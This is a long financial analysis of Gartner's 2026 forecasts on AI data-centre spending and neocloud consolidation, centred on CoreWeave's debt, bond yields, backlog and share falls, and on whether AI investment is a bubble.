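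Gartner forecasts that spending on AI-optimised IaaS will grow 38% a year, from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, but neoclouds have to share that market with hyperscalers. If CoreWeave kept spending $37 billion a year, the middle of its 2026 range, it would have $185 billion of equipment less than five years old by the end of 2030. To earn 12% on that equipment over five-year lives, it would need about $51 billion a year after running costs, or about $43 billion if a third of the money went on buildings that last twenty years. Either would be a large share for one company in a $174 billion market.

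### Is the June forecast consistent with the October one?

On 23 June Gartner (2026) forecast that neoclouds would take 20%, or about $53 billion, of a $267 billion "AI cloud market" by 2030. Less than four months later it predicted that over 80% of neoclouds would lose their independence by 2030.

The two market totals are consistent. The AI cloud market is presumably broader than AI-optimised IaaS and may include software platforms that run on the rented chips. If all $53 billion came from renting out AI computing power, neoclouds would have 31% of the $174 billion market, which is plausible for companies that specialise in it. If their share of that market were also 20%, they would earn $35 billion from it and about $18 billion from the rest of the AI cloud market.

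As 许 pointed out, the number of companies can also fall while their market grows. Suppose there are 50 neoclouds and the ten largest earn nine-tenths of the revenue. If the other 40 closed, Gartner's 80% forecast would come true, but the group would lose only a tenth of its revenue. If two survivors split the $53 billion equally, each would have about $27 billion a year, roughly twice what analysts expect CoreWeave to earn in 2026.

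The June and October forecasts can both come true if the largest neoclouds survive or buy each other, because their revenue would still count towards the 20%. If hyperscalers such as Microsoft or Google buy the largest ones, that revenue would move to the hyperscalers' 80%, and the forecasts probably couldn't both come true.

Readers can also infer little about CoreWeave in particular from the prediction, because Gartner counts a start-up with one rented hall of chips the same as a company with $13 billion of revenue. Gartner did not publish a list of neoclouds or say how many there are, so outsiders will find it hard to check the 80% figure in 2030.

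Gartner's descriptions of the neocloud business are harder to reconcile than its numbers. In June Castera said neoclouds were "differentiated", partly because some offered protection from foreign legal claims. In October Gartner predicted that the "lack of a differentiating business model" would help drive most of them out of the market. Both statements can be right if neoclouds differ from hyperscalers but resemble one another. For example, a bank may prefer a neocloud to Amazon because it is cheaper and keeps data in the country, then find five neoclouds with those advantages and choose the cheapest.

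Castera and Dorosh were also advising buyers, and a neocloud may offer buyers a good deal while being a poor business itself. In June Gartner told technology managers to look beyond the large cloud companies and evaluate neoclouds, while adapting their "financial and risk management strategies". Dorosh warned them against treating neoclouds as a short-term fix for chip shortages. A manager who followed that advice and signed a five-year contract now has reason to ask what happens to the service if the supplier is sold. This matters most to customers who chose a European neocloud to keep their data out of reach of American courts, since a sale to an American company could undo that protection.

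If both forecasts are right, neoclouds are spending far too much. If CoreWeave kept spending at its 2026 rate, it alone would need $43 billion to $51 billion a year by the end of 2030, not including electricity and staff. That is nearly all the revenue Gartner expects for all neoclouds worldwide.

But Gartner's AI-optimised IaaS figures may leave out much of what neoclouds earn, because they measure "end-user spending". If Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and sells the computing power to a bank, the bank's payment to Microsoft is end-user spending, but Microsoft's payment to CoreWeave may not be. CoreWeave's expected revenue is 35% of the $37.5 billion projected for 2026, a surprisingly high share for one company when Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the same service. If payments like Microsoft's are excluded, neoclouds could earn more than the $174 billion forecast suggests, and the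 case against them would be weaker, though they would still depend heavily on a few large customers.

### What bond yields and default insurance measure

When CoreWeave borrows by selling bonds, it promises fixed interest payments and repayment on a set date. Investors can then trade the bonds. If they worry that the company will not pay, the price falls and the *yield* rises. The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price and receives every promised payment.

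Suppose a bond pays $9 a year for five years and then repays $100. A buyer who pays $100 gets a yield of 9%. If the price falls to $77, the yield is 16%, because the buyer pays less for the same promised payments. The higher yield raises the cost of new borrowing for the company, including any it needs to repay old debts, but the company still pays $9 a year on the existing bond.

A buyer earns the 16% only if CoreWeave pays in full. Ten-year US government bonds, which investors consider very unlikely to default, yielded a little over 5% in mid-October. The difference of about eleven percentage points mostly compensates buyers for the risk that CoreWeave will not pay. Investors commonly call a company's bonds distressed when this difference exceeds ten points.

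Default insurance gives a more direct measure. An investor pays a yearly fee, and if the company defaults, the seller makes up the loss on the bonds. Traders quote the fee in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. In mid-October the fee for CoreWeave was around 1,000 basis points, or 10%, so insuring $100 of its debt cost about $10 a year.

Traders can estimate the chance of default from the fee. If bondholders would recover $40 of every $100 in a default, the insurer would pay the other $60. The insurer then breaks even on a $10 fee if the company has about a one-in-six chance of defaulting each year. At that rate, the company's chance of getting through five years without defaulting is 0.833⁵, or about 40%, so its chance of default is about 60%. BNN Bloomberg gave a figure of nearly 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier.

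The result depends on how much bondholders would recover. The same fee would imply a 49% chance of default if they recovered $20, and a 76% chance if they recovered $60. Insurers also charge extra for taking on risk, so these percentages usually overstate how often companies default. The doubling in a year is better evidence that investors had become more worried.

These figures also don't test Gartner's prediction about independence, because a neocloud can default, renegotiate its debt and remain independent.

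### What happened between 13 and 16 October

AI shares were already falling when Gartner published its warning. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, reported that the main index of semiconductor shares fell for a sixth straight session on 14 October, so the run began on 7 October. The index was down 7.5% for the month. Several technology companies, including Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia, had also postponed stock market listings. CoreWeave's bonds fell on 13 October.

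On Wednesday the US government reported that consumer prices had risen faster than economists expected in September. Investors took this as a sign that interest rates would stay high or rise, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.30%. CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day, which pushed their yields above 15%. Its shares had their worst day since February, when investors reacted badly to a plan to double capital spending.

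*Gartner警告3.5万亿美元AI基建或减值 CoreWeave急跌15.46%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, reported that CoreWeave fell 15.46% to close at $65.78, which implies a previous close of about $77.80. Investors traded 107 million CoreWeave shares, more than three and a half times the daily average of the previous three months. The table combines the article's figures for CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle with Kobie's figures for the three hardware makers.

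| Company | Main business | Fall on 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | renting out AI computing power | 15.5% |
| Dell | computers, servers and storage | 11% |
| Nebius | renting out AI computing power | 10.1% |
| Oracle | business software and cloud computing | 8.8% |
| HPE | servers, storage and networks | 8% |
| NetApp | data storage | 7% |

Some of these falls followed large gains. Dell's share price had risen by more than 300% over the previous year, so investors who had held the shares throughout had still more than tripled their money.

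CoreWeave's shares fell another 6% on Thursday before the New York market opened, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. Shares in South Korean data-centre and AI computing companies also fell sharply. CoreWeave's shares lost nearly 25% over the week.

By Thursday the companies in the semiconductor index had lost more than $1.6 trillion of market value. That loss doesn't count towards Gartner's $3.5 trillion, which concerns the book value of data centres and their equipment.

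### Did Gartner cause the falls?

On 19 October a CNBC headline presented Gartner's analyst as the person behind the rout. Dhruvaraj's article about the warning in the New Indian Express was last updated at 1:57 pm on 14 October. If the newspaper uses Indian time, that was 4:27 am in New York, about five hours before the stock market opened. Investors could have read the warning before the main trading session began, so it could have had some influence on the falls.

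However, the warning can't have started the decline. Semiconductor shares had been falling for a week, and investors had been selling CoreWeave's bonds since at least the day before. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had risen a great deal over the previous year. At most, Gartner gave investors another reason to sell on Wednesday.

The Barclays downgrade explains the falls in Dell, HPE and NetApp better than Gartner's warning does. Barclays named all three companies, and the warning gave investors no particular reason to sell them ahead of other suppliers. Kobie linked the falls to the downgrade and mentioned the warning as happening "at the same time", without saying that it moved prices.

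CoreWeave and Nebius are harder cases because both are neoclouds, whose shares investors would have sold if they had believed Gartner's prediction. But rising interest rates also do the most harm to companies that need to borrow heavily, so CoreWeave falling furthest doesn't show whether the prediction or interest rates mattered more.

Interest rates can't fully explain the falls either. By the end of Wednesday the rise in long-term government yields had reversed, but CoreWeave still closed 15% down. Phillips and Peck thought investors were buying government bonds for safety because they were nervous about AI, in which case the fall in AI shares was by then pushing interest rates down. Rates would also have little direct effect on CoreWeave's bonds. A rise in yield from 15% to 15.2% takes less than 1% off the price of the five-year bond in the earlier example.

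The day after the fall, Phillips and Peck wrote that its immediate cause was "tough to pinpoint". They suggested rising interest rates as one possible factor and did not mention Gartner. 观点新媒体 paired the warning with CoreWeave's fall in its headline, which suggests a connection, but its text described them in turn without claiming that the warning caused the fall.

Much of the coverage also came too late to affect Wednesday's trading. Bloomberg's article and Gibson's reprint of the release appeared on 15 October, and Dina's article on 17 October. Professional investors may have seen the research sooner, because some of Gartner's customers are investment firms. Still, the warning more likely added to Thursday's selling, once more people had heard about it, than caused Wednesday's much larger fall.

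Share prices early on Wednesday morning would provide a better test. Some investors trade before the market opens, and the US government publishes its inflation figures at 8:30 am New York time, roughly four hours after Dhruvaraj's article. If CoreWeave had fallen sharply in those four hours, Gartner's warning would be a much more likely cause. The press accounts give only the fall for the whole day, so they don't separate the effect of the warning from that of the inflation figures.

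Gartner also told investors little new about CoreWeave, whose accounts already showed its debts and losses. Bain had published a larger estimate of the industry's revenue gap in September. A well-known firm can still move prices by repeating familiar worries, because investors who read the warning may expect others to sell and try to sell first. That could explain part of the fall, but the bond market shows that investors were worried before they had Gartner's numbers.

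### How investors and analysts read the falls

John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the financial data company PitchBook, was mainly worried about refinancing. He told Phillips and Peck that investors were "taking a dim view of speculative borrowing" that companies would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates". This worry is more immediate than Gartner's, because a neocloud could fail in 2028 if nobody would lend it the money to repay an old loan, even if there would have been enough demand in 2030 for every chip it owned.

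Even if CoreWeave could spend all of its expected 2026 revenue on equipment, it would need at least another $22 billion to meet its capex plan. Borrowing that amount at 15% instead of 9% would add $1.3 billion a year in interest, which is large compared with its expected loss of $2.13 billion. CoreWeave may be able to borrow at lower rates than its bond yields, because lenders generally charge less when a loan is secured by chips or a customer's payments. It could also sell new shares, but raising $1 billion would have taken about 15.2 million shares at Wednesday's closing price, compared with 12.9 million at Tuesday's.

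These yields make Gartner's 12% hurdle rate look even more modest for CoreWeave. An investor who could buy its bonds at a 15% yield would have little reason to accept an expected 12% return from its data centres.

Atkins called CoreWeave a "bellwether for the riskier cusp of hyperscaler sentiment", meaning that its bonds are an early sign of how investors feel about riskier AI building. BNN Bloomberg reported that AI spending was straining cash flow even at Alphabet. But a high yield on CoreWeave's bonds is weak evidence about Alphabet, which has other income to pay its lenders.

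The opposite view came mainly from CoreWeave, whose chief executive told staff that the market sometimes acts irrationally. Phillips and Peck conceded that "markets overshoot all the time", but they thought the episode had shaken confidence in the AI boom.

Shareholders usually get little or nothing when a company defaults. If CoreWeave really had a 63% chance of default, a price of $65.78 would make sense only if its shares would be worth about $178 if it avoided default, more than twice their price before Wednesday's fall. Either shareholders were hoping for gains on that scale or they thought default much less likely than the insurance fee implied. Investors could therefore think the fall too large or too small, depending on whether they trusted the company's contracts or the bond market.

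Lower share prices could also make neoclouds cheaper to buy and so hasten the consolidation that Gartner predicts. But a buyer would also have to take on or repay the company's debts, so the total price would fall by a smaller percentage than the shares. A hyperscaler that wanted only the chips and the power supply might prefer to wait for a default and buy them from the lenders.

After the market falls, Gartner still expected AI server spending to grow in 2027. On 13 November it named neoclouds and hyperscalers as sources of that growth, and linked its mention of neoclouds to its October warning about them. If lenders keep asking for 15% interest, many neoclouds will struggle to pay for their share of the spending.

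## How AI providers and their suppliers responded

CoreWeave, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not reply directly to Gartner in press accounts of their remarks about the neoclouds. All three addressed the same question, whether companies that build AI data centres can pay for them, and CoreWeave also published new spending plans in November. The lack of a reply doesn't mean they accepted Gartner's figures, since companies rarely answer forecasts. CoreWeave's managers also had a more urgent problem in mid-October, when investors were selling its shares and bonds.

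The closest thing to a direct reply came from an investor in CoreWeave. Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI 'neocloud' provider will claw its …*, listed Gartner's 80% forecast among the reasons to worry about the company, then reported that Evan Schlossman of the fund Neostellar Capital thought the critics were wrong. Neostellar bought $25 million of CoreWeave shares in 2024. The next year it sold 40% of them at a gain of $15 million, recovering its full investment, and it still owned the rest.

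### CoreWeave's defence of its debt

In the 14 October memo in which he called the market irrational, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, also told staff that he was confident in the company's backlog, which "more than supports all of our debt obligations" (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). The memo appears to have been a response to a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields that had spread widely on X the day before.

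Brannin McBee, a CoreWeave co-founder, went further in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He said the debt did not worry him at all, because the company had borrowed to grow faster, and that if it stopped building, its cash flow would immediately be strongly positive. In the Wallstreetcn article *CoreWeave股价暴跌15%债券入困境*, 鲍 reported these remarks alongside analysts' forecasts, which allow a rough check of the cash flow claim. Analysts expected CoreWeave to spend about $25 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in. Its capex plan was then about $37 billion, so without capex it would have taken in about $12 billion more than it spent.

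McBee is therefore probably right that cash flow would turn positive. But $12 billion is nearly all of CoreWeave's expected revenue for the year, and a company can't normally keep that much after paying for electricity, staff and interest. Some of it probably comes from customers who pay in advance for data centres CoreWeave hasn't built yet, and some may reflect equipment it has received but not yet paid for. The advance payments would end if CoreWeave stopped building. The calculation also leaves out loan repayments.

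### What a backlog proves

At the end of June, CoreWeave had a backlog of $103.7 billion, about twice the $52 billion it owed in debt and leases. Schlossman told Edwards that the contracts behind the backlog were "take-or-pay", which means customers must pay whether or not they use the computing power, and that the customers were extremely creditworthy.

Customers have signed contracts worth eight times CoreWeave's 2026 revenue, which is good evidence of demand for its chips. But Intrator compared revenue with debt, and a company has to spend much of its revenue before it can repay lenders.

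Suppose a neocloud buys $100 of chips with $20 of its own money and $80 borrowed at 9%, to be repaid over four years. A customer signs a four-year take-or-pay contract at $30 a year, so the backlog is $120. The neocloud pays its lenders $24.69 a year, or about $99 in total, and the backlog more than covers the debt, as Intrator said of CoreWeave's backlog. Electricity and staff cost another $4 a year, so after four years the neocloud has recovered about $5 of its $20.

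The next contract then decides whether the neocloud makes money:

| What happens after year four | What the neocloud keeps, after putting in $20 | Yearly return on the $100 of chips |
|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves and nobody else rents the chips | $5 | 1.6% |
| The customer renews for two years at $15 a year | $27 | about 8% |

In both cases the neocloud repays its lenders in full but misses Gartner's 12%. Intrator's statement about debt and Gartner's forecast about returns can therefore both be true.

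Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, told the *Financial Times* that CoreWeave rents many of its buildings on long leases, while its contracts with customers are relatively short. Chalfin asked why customers would renew if there is a glut of computing power when those contracts end. If they didn't, CoreWeave would still owe rent on the buildings. It reported operating lease liabilities of $16.3 billion in its June accounts.

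CoreWeave expected to earn only 41% of its June backlog by the end of 2028. That is about $42.5 billion in total, or $17 billion a year. The total is less than the $52 billion CoreWeave already owed, though much of that debt also falls due later.

CoreWeave will probably borrow more, because it has not yet built everything it has promised. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026), part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service. Analysts expected it to spend $71 billion more than it took in from 2026 through 2028. The June debt figure already included some of that money, but CoreWeave would have to raise much of the rest to deliver what customers had ordered. Comparing the whole backlog with the debt at a single date therefore makes CoreWeave look safer than it is.

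Late construction is expensive too. In the example, a six-month delay would add $3.60 of interest, most of the $5 that the neocloud keeps from the first contract. A delay might also give the customer a way out of the contract. Edwards pointed to Oracle, which in September cited "force majeure" to the developer of a data centre in New Mexico that might not be ready in 2028. A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contract when events outside its control interfere. It would not normally help a customer that had changed its mind, so take-or-pay contracts protect CoreWeave against customers losing interest in AI, at least until the contracts expire.

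CoreWeave's contracts protect it only if its customers can pay. Its three largest customers supplied 72% of its revenue in the second quarter, and Deutscher reported that much of the backlog came from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft and Meta can pay from the profits of other businesses, but OpenAI relies on AI revenue and its investors, so the safety of the $103.7 billion backlog depends on how much of it comes from OpenAI. If AI revenue disappoints as badly as Gartner expects, OpenAI would be short of money when CoreWeave most needed its payments.

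### Musk on lenders and unfinished data centres

Musk agreed with Gartner about the neoclouds' prospects but gave a different reason. On 24 October he wrote on X that he expected "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers". EconoTimes pointed out that he named no projects, gave no quantities and did not link the prediction to neoclouds or Gartner's forecast. In a second post the next day, according to Business Matters' *Musk and Gartner Warn of Heavy Realities for Neoclouds* (2026), Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, with very few left at the end.

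He argued that a neocloud must pay for buildings, power and chips before it earns much income, and that most lenders had stopped lending to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. If his count of neoclouds is right, Gartner's forecast means more than 160 will lose their independence by 2030.

Gartner's and Musk's warnings have less in common than the headline in Business Matters suggests. Gartner expects owners to finish their data centres and then earn too little from them, whereas Musk was describing chips that earn nothing because their data centres aren't finished. In an earlier reply about CoreWeave's bonds, which 鲍 reported in Chinese, Musk had said that demand for such data centres really was high, but that raising money for them was quite different from building them. If he is right, the neoclouds' main trouble is finance and construction, and those that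 finish their data centres should find customers.

Unfinished buildings can still lead to the write-downs that Gartner warned about, because chips lose value while they sit unused. If $100 of chips would be worth running for five years but spent the first year in a warehouse, they would have to earn $36.87 in each of the remaining four years to return 12% a year. That is about a third more than the $27.74 a year they would have needed to earn if they had started on time.

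Musk runs SpaceX, which competes for chips, power and loans with the neoclouds he was writing about, and could buy their equipment cheaply if they fail. His second post also flattered SpaceX, saying it could borrow $40 billion to buy AI chips because it had an investment-grade credit rating and steady income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. These interests don't make his argument wrong, and Gartner made much the same one about hyperscalers, but his view shouldn't count as independent support for Gartner's.

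His claim about lenders is partly right. CoreWeave has little income outside AI data centres. By November it had given up on one kind of borrowing, but it still expected to find lenders for another.

### CoreWeave's plans in November

CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results on 10 November. Revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, beating analysts' expectations, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). The net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. The table compares the company's figures before and after Gartner's warning. Its November capex and backlog figures come from *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026).

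| | Before the warning | November |
|---|---|---|
| Capex planned for 2026 | $35–39 billion | $37–39 billion |
| Revenue expected for 2026 | $12.4–13.2 billion | $13–13.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating income expected for 2026 | $0.96–1.15 billion | $1.275–1.375 billion |
| Backlog | $103.7 billion | about $132.5 billion |
| Net interest in the latest quarter | $640 million | $846 million |

CoreWeave's backlog grew by nearly $29 billion in a quarter, even after the company delivered $3.66 billion of services, so customers were still signing large contracts. But if the new figure is for the end of September, as is usual for third-quarter results, they signed before Gartner's warning and before the worst of the market falls.

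Interest was the main reason for the loss. Before interest and tax, CoreWeave made about $137 million in the quarter, or roughly $550 million a year. That is about 1% of the $52 billion it owed in June, which matches Luria's estimate of its return. The return should improve as unfinished data centres open, since CoreWeave is paying for them now but earning nothing from them yet. Luria objected that even CoreWeave's own target return of 4% to 5% was below its borrowing cost of about 9%. That target is also far below Gartner's 12%.

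Intrator gave a much higher figure the day after the results. A CNBC interviewer asked why CoreWeave did not buy back its own bonds, which then yielded about 15%. Buying them back would save the company that 15% a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO says he can beat 15% bond yields* (2026) quoted his answer: "I can deploy the capital at a higher rate of return." If new data centres earn more than 15%, they easily pass Gartner's test.

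The 1%, 4% to 5% and 15% figures may measure different things. A company with half its sites under construction can have a low average return this year and still expect a high return on its next contract. Intrator offered no calculation, but he cancelled a plan that sold his shares automatically, so he has more to lose if he is wrong. CoreWeave's three co-founders had already sold about $2 billion of shares during 2026, according to 鲍. McBee described the sales as diversification and said most of their wealth was still in the company.

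CoreWeave's borrowing plans suggest more caution than Intrator's answer does. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current yields the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt, which gives lenders no claim on particular assets. If CoreWeave could reliably earn well over 15%, even that debt would be worth taking on, though the company may be avoiding it only because it has cheaper options. Agrawal planned new loans tied to specific contracts, and Intrator expected customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the money needed in 2027.

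Each of these choices makes the backlog less useful to CoreWeave's existing bondholders. Lenders who finance a particular contract will want the first claim on its payments, which leaves less for other creditors. Advance payments have a similar effect. Suppose a customer pays $10 today for computing power that CoreWeave will supply in 2028, and CoreWeave spends the cash on a building. The $10 stays in the backlog until 2028 because CoreWeave has not yet earned it. A backlog of $132.5 billion could therefore bring in a good deal less than that in new money.

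Under the plan, if CoreWeave spent $38 billion again in 2027 and had to raise all of it, customers and suppliers would have to provide more than $19 billion, well above the company's total revenue for 2026. They would then bear much of the risk that lenders no longer wanted. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, still called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" after the results.

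This way of raising money could help Gartner's 80% forecast come true. Business Matters quoted Gartner as saying that "ceasing independent operations" could mean partnerships as well as acquisitions and failure. A neocloud that relies on Microsoft and Nvidia to pay for its data centres might count as having entered such a partnership, even if it never merges or defaults, which would make the forecast much easier to meet.

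### Nvidia's double role

Huang's view of neoclouds was the most favourable. According to Business Matters, he said demand for their services was very strong. Nvidia is well placed to know how many chips neoclouds want, but it profits when they order more, and it has invested in CoreWeave. If it also helps CoreWeave pay for equipment in 2027, some of the money will return to Nvidia as chip sales. Those sales would be weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer paying with income from AI, because Nvidia would have helped finance them.

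Strong demand also doesn't answer the doubts about finance, so Huang and Musk could both be right.

### Did spending continue at its "current pace"?

CoreWeave met Gartner's condition for 2026. After the warning, it raised the bottom of its capital spending range by $2 billion and left the top unchanged, which lifted the midpoint from $37 billion to $38 billion.

This is weak evidence of whether the warning changed anyone's mind. By November, CoreWeave must have ordered nearly all the equipment it would receive by December, and its contracts with customers also commit it to build. Even if it had taken Gartner's forecast seriously on 14 October, it could still have reported the same capex four weeks later. CoreWeave's plans for 2027 are more informative, and they suggest it will build about as much as its customers are willing to fund.

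CoreWeave is also too small to show whether Gartner's condition will be met. Its $38 billion is about 4% of Gartner's total for 2026, while BNN Bloomberg put the expected spending of the American technology giants at more than $700 billion. If those companies raised their budgets by 6% in 2027, the increase would exceed CoreWeave's $38 billion. Their capex guidance for 2027 is therefore a far better test of Gartner's condition than anything a neocloud announces, though it covers only the first of the four years over which Gartner expects providers to spend $6 trillion.

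Gartner itself did not expect a slowdown. In November it forecast that spending on AI-optimised servers would rise by 81% in 2027, whereas its October totals imply capex growth of about 17% a year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because part of the rise in server spending comes from higher prices and some of the buyers are not AI providers. But if server spending grows anywhere near that fast, providers will exceed the pace of spending in Gartner's warning, and the neoclouds' trouble with lenders will have done little to slow them.

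Spending can also move from one company to another without falling. Business Matters reported that Mercor, an AI start-up, and Anduril, a defence technology company, were raising money to build their own data centres, which would make them less dependent on outside suppliers. Every such project takes a possible customer away from the neoclouds, but the total spending that Gartner is worried about stays the same, or rises if the neoclouds build anyway.

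## Whether the warning shows that AI spending is a bubble

Gartner did not use the word "bubble" or discuss share prices in its October press release, which Gibson reprinted. A year earlier, Fierce Network had quoted Gartner analyst Will Sommer as saying that consolidation among AI companies was different from a bubble. In Gartner's announcement at the time, he called the consolidation "not a sign of inevitable economic crisis".

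The word "bubble" came from journalists instead. Louda's article included a reader poll on whether AI was a new bubble for investors. A day after the warning, Collins (2026), in *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, wrote that AI infrastructure had cost $1.5 trillion so far and that earning it back might require replacing 250 million jobs. The article's summary called this "a $2.5 trillion bubble".

### Three kinds of bubble

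The analyst Azeem Azhar defined a bubble as a rapid rise in prices and investment in which valuations "drift materially away" from what the assets can realistically earn, according to a November 2025 article in Fortune. In a boom, earnings eventually catch up, and Azhar thought at the time that AI was still a boom. His definition combines prices and investment, but people arguing about AI in 2026 used "bubble" for three different problems.

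| | What has gone wrong | Test | How it can happen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price bubble | Investors pay more for shares than future profits can justify | How fast must profits grow to justify the price, and is that plausible? | Data centres are full and free of debt, but investors pay 200 times profits |
| Capacity bubble | Companies build more than customers will pay for | Will customers pay enough over the equipment's life to cover its cost? | Half the data centres stand empty, but shares are cheap and owners built from savings |
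| Debt bubble | Borrowers can repay old lenders only with money from new ones | Could borrowers keep paying if nobody lent to them for two years? | Data centres are full and shares are cheap, but a ten-year project depends on a three-year loan |

A share price can be tested by working out how much growth would justify it. Suppose a company will pay shareholders $5 a share next year and investors want a 9% return. The standard formula divides the payment by the required return minus the growth rate. If the payment grows by 4% a year forever, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $100. At 6% growth it is worth $167. Someone who pays $250 is counting on 7% growth forever, which is faster than almost any economy can sustain. Analysts usually allow for a few years of much faster growth first, so they can reach very different values for the same AI company.

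The economist Hyman Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups. The safest can pay the interest and repay the loan from their income. Others can pay the interest but must borrow again to repay the loan. The most fragile must borrow even to pay the interest, and they fail soon after lenders lose confidence.

### From Gartner's figures to "AI is a bubble"

Someone who wants to use Gartner's warning as proof of a bubble has to add several claims to it.

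| Claim | Does Gartner make it? |
|---|---|
| AI providers will spend about $7 trillion from 2026 through 2030 | yes |
| Data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by then and will get at most $3.6 trillion | yes |
| More than $3.5 trillion of spending could therefore be exposed to impairment | yes, if spending continues at its current pace |
| Customers will never pay enough to cover the cost of the capacity | no, though it comes close for companies that rent out AI computing power |
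| Share prices assume that customers will pay enough | no |
| Owners can pay their debts only if investors stay optimistic | no |
| AI is a bubble | no |

Gartner comes closest to describing a capacity bubble. Sommer expects a new generation of chips to replace the current one before most companies that rent out AI computing power recover their investment. But an older chip can keep earning money after a better one appears, as Nvidia's A100 has. Gartner also leaves open a 12% return from the end of 2032, which would be impossible if customers never paid for the capacity.

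The lack of a claim about share prices is a bigger gap, because the companies with the most to write down are not always those whose shares could fall furthest. Nvidia mostly sells chips to data-centre owners, so it would have little to write down if the data centres earned too little, but its shares could still collapse if those customers stopped buying. Nvidia alone makes up 11.31% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, according to the technology writer Ed Zitron. In *AI Had Better Work Out*, Zitron (2026) put the combined market value of Nvidia, Google and Microsoft at $13.5 trillion.

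Most writers who used Gartner's figures in the bubble debate were pessimistic. Hong called the revenue gap a "multitrillion-dollar chasm" and later set out Gartner's forecasts under the subheading "The math doesn't lie". The arithmetic is right, but the size of the gap depends on the assumption that owners must recover their costs by 2030. Cooter went further and concluded that much of the investment would never make a return. Avdeev cited the forecast alongside the International Monetary Fund's worries about an AI bubble, although Gartner's calculation concerns returns on data centres, whereas the fund monitors threats to the whole financial system.

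Optimists could use the same research, and 许 expected brokers to do so by telling investors that strong companies would absorb weak ones. Two days after the warning, in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, Albergotti (2026) argued against a different fear, that mounting debt was about to burst the bubble.

### Share prices

Zitron called the rise in AI stocks one of the largest stock bubbles in modern history, if not the largest. By his count, nine companies whose value depends partly on AI make up 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100. A nearly identical group, with Oracle in place of CoreWeave, makes up 28.9% of the S&P 500. He argued that these companies can keep their valuations only by continuing to spend or earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and more every quarter.

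Those percentages show how many people would lose money if share prices fell, but an index can depend on a few companies without their shares being too expensive. Zitron's figures for household wealth have the same limitation. Shares made up 37.9% of US household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25.9% at the end of 2000, when technology shares had already fallen far from their peak.

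The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) counted the current period as the sixth of speculative excess in US shares, using data that the economist Robert Shiller had published by November 2025. After the five earlier surges, the S&P 500 fell by between 20% and 33%. Those falls suggest how far shares could drop, but they are little help in predicting when. By November, 53% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey cited by IEEE ComSoc thought AI shares had reached bubble proportions, just below the record of 54% a month earlier.

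By March 2026 one economist thought the share bubble had already burst, but warned that a rarer kind of bubble was still growing (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). The economist doubted that AI companies could sustain their rapidly growing earnings. Nvidia's revenue had just risen by 73% in a year. If its profits grew at that rate for two years and its share price stayed the same, a price of 40 times profits would fall to about 13 times. Fast growth can therefore make an expensive share cheap, but only if the profits last, and Nvidia's profits depend on its customers' capital spending.

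The hyperscalers' profits also depended partly on AI valuations. According to a reader's comment on the IEEE ComSoc article, which cited the *Financial Times* and *Fortune*, the five largest hyperscalers reported $155 billion of income in the first quarter of 2026, of which $49 billion came from Alphabet's and Amazon's stakes in private companies. Without those gains, the group's income would have been $106 billion, and a valuation of 25 times profits would have been about 37 times. Much of those gains came from the rising value of AI companies such as Anthropic, so a fall in AI valuations would reduce both the hyperscalers' share prices and the profits that seemed to justify them.

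### Capacity

Lovelock's position seems to have changed the most during the year, though less than his statements suggest. In January he told CIO Dive, "I can't answer if there's a stock market problem", but he was sure revenue would flow into AI. In October he co-wrote the research that forecast a huge revenue shortfall, and he said the supply of computing power exceeded demand. However, in January he was talking about revenue for the whole AI industry, and the October research counted only the part that pays for data centres. According to Decision Marketing's *Drive for AI and data to push tech spend over $6trillion*, he has also described AI as the start of a "new super cycle" in which some companies will be "limping along for a while".

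People who say there is too much capacity often disagree about how much revenue would be enough. A panel at the Swiss business school IMD (2026) started from a claim that $400 billion of AI capex over two years needed to generate $2 trillion of revenue by 2030. That is $5 of revenue per dollar spent, compared with $4 in Bain's calculation and about $1.20 in Gartner's. The same spending could therefore look like a bubble by the ratio in the panel's claim and still easily meet Gartner's.

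The job figure in Collins's article better shows how hard the target would be to reach. Spread over 250 million jobs, $2.5 trillion comes to $10,000 a job. An employer in a rich country might pay that much to replace a $60,000 salary. Finding 250 million jobs that AI can do is harder, since that is more than the US workforce.

In 2026, though, AI computing power was scarce. IO+, a Dutch technology site, had suggested in 2025 that people watch for neoclouds cutting prices to fill their racks, but rental prices for some older chips rose. IO+ had also called it "very possible" that boards would demand proof of returns and pause capital spending in 2026, but the largest cloud companies sharply increased theirs.

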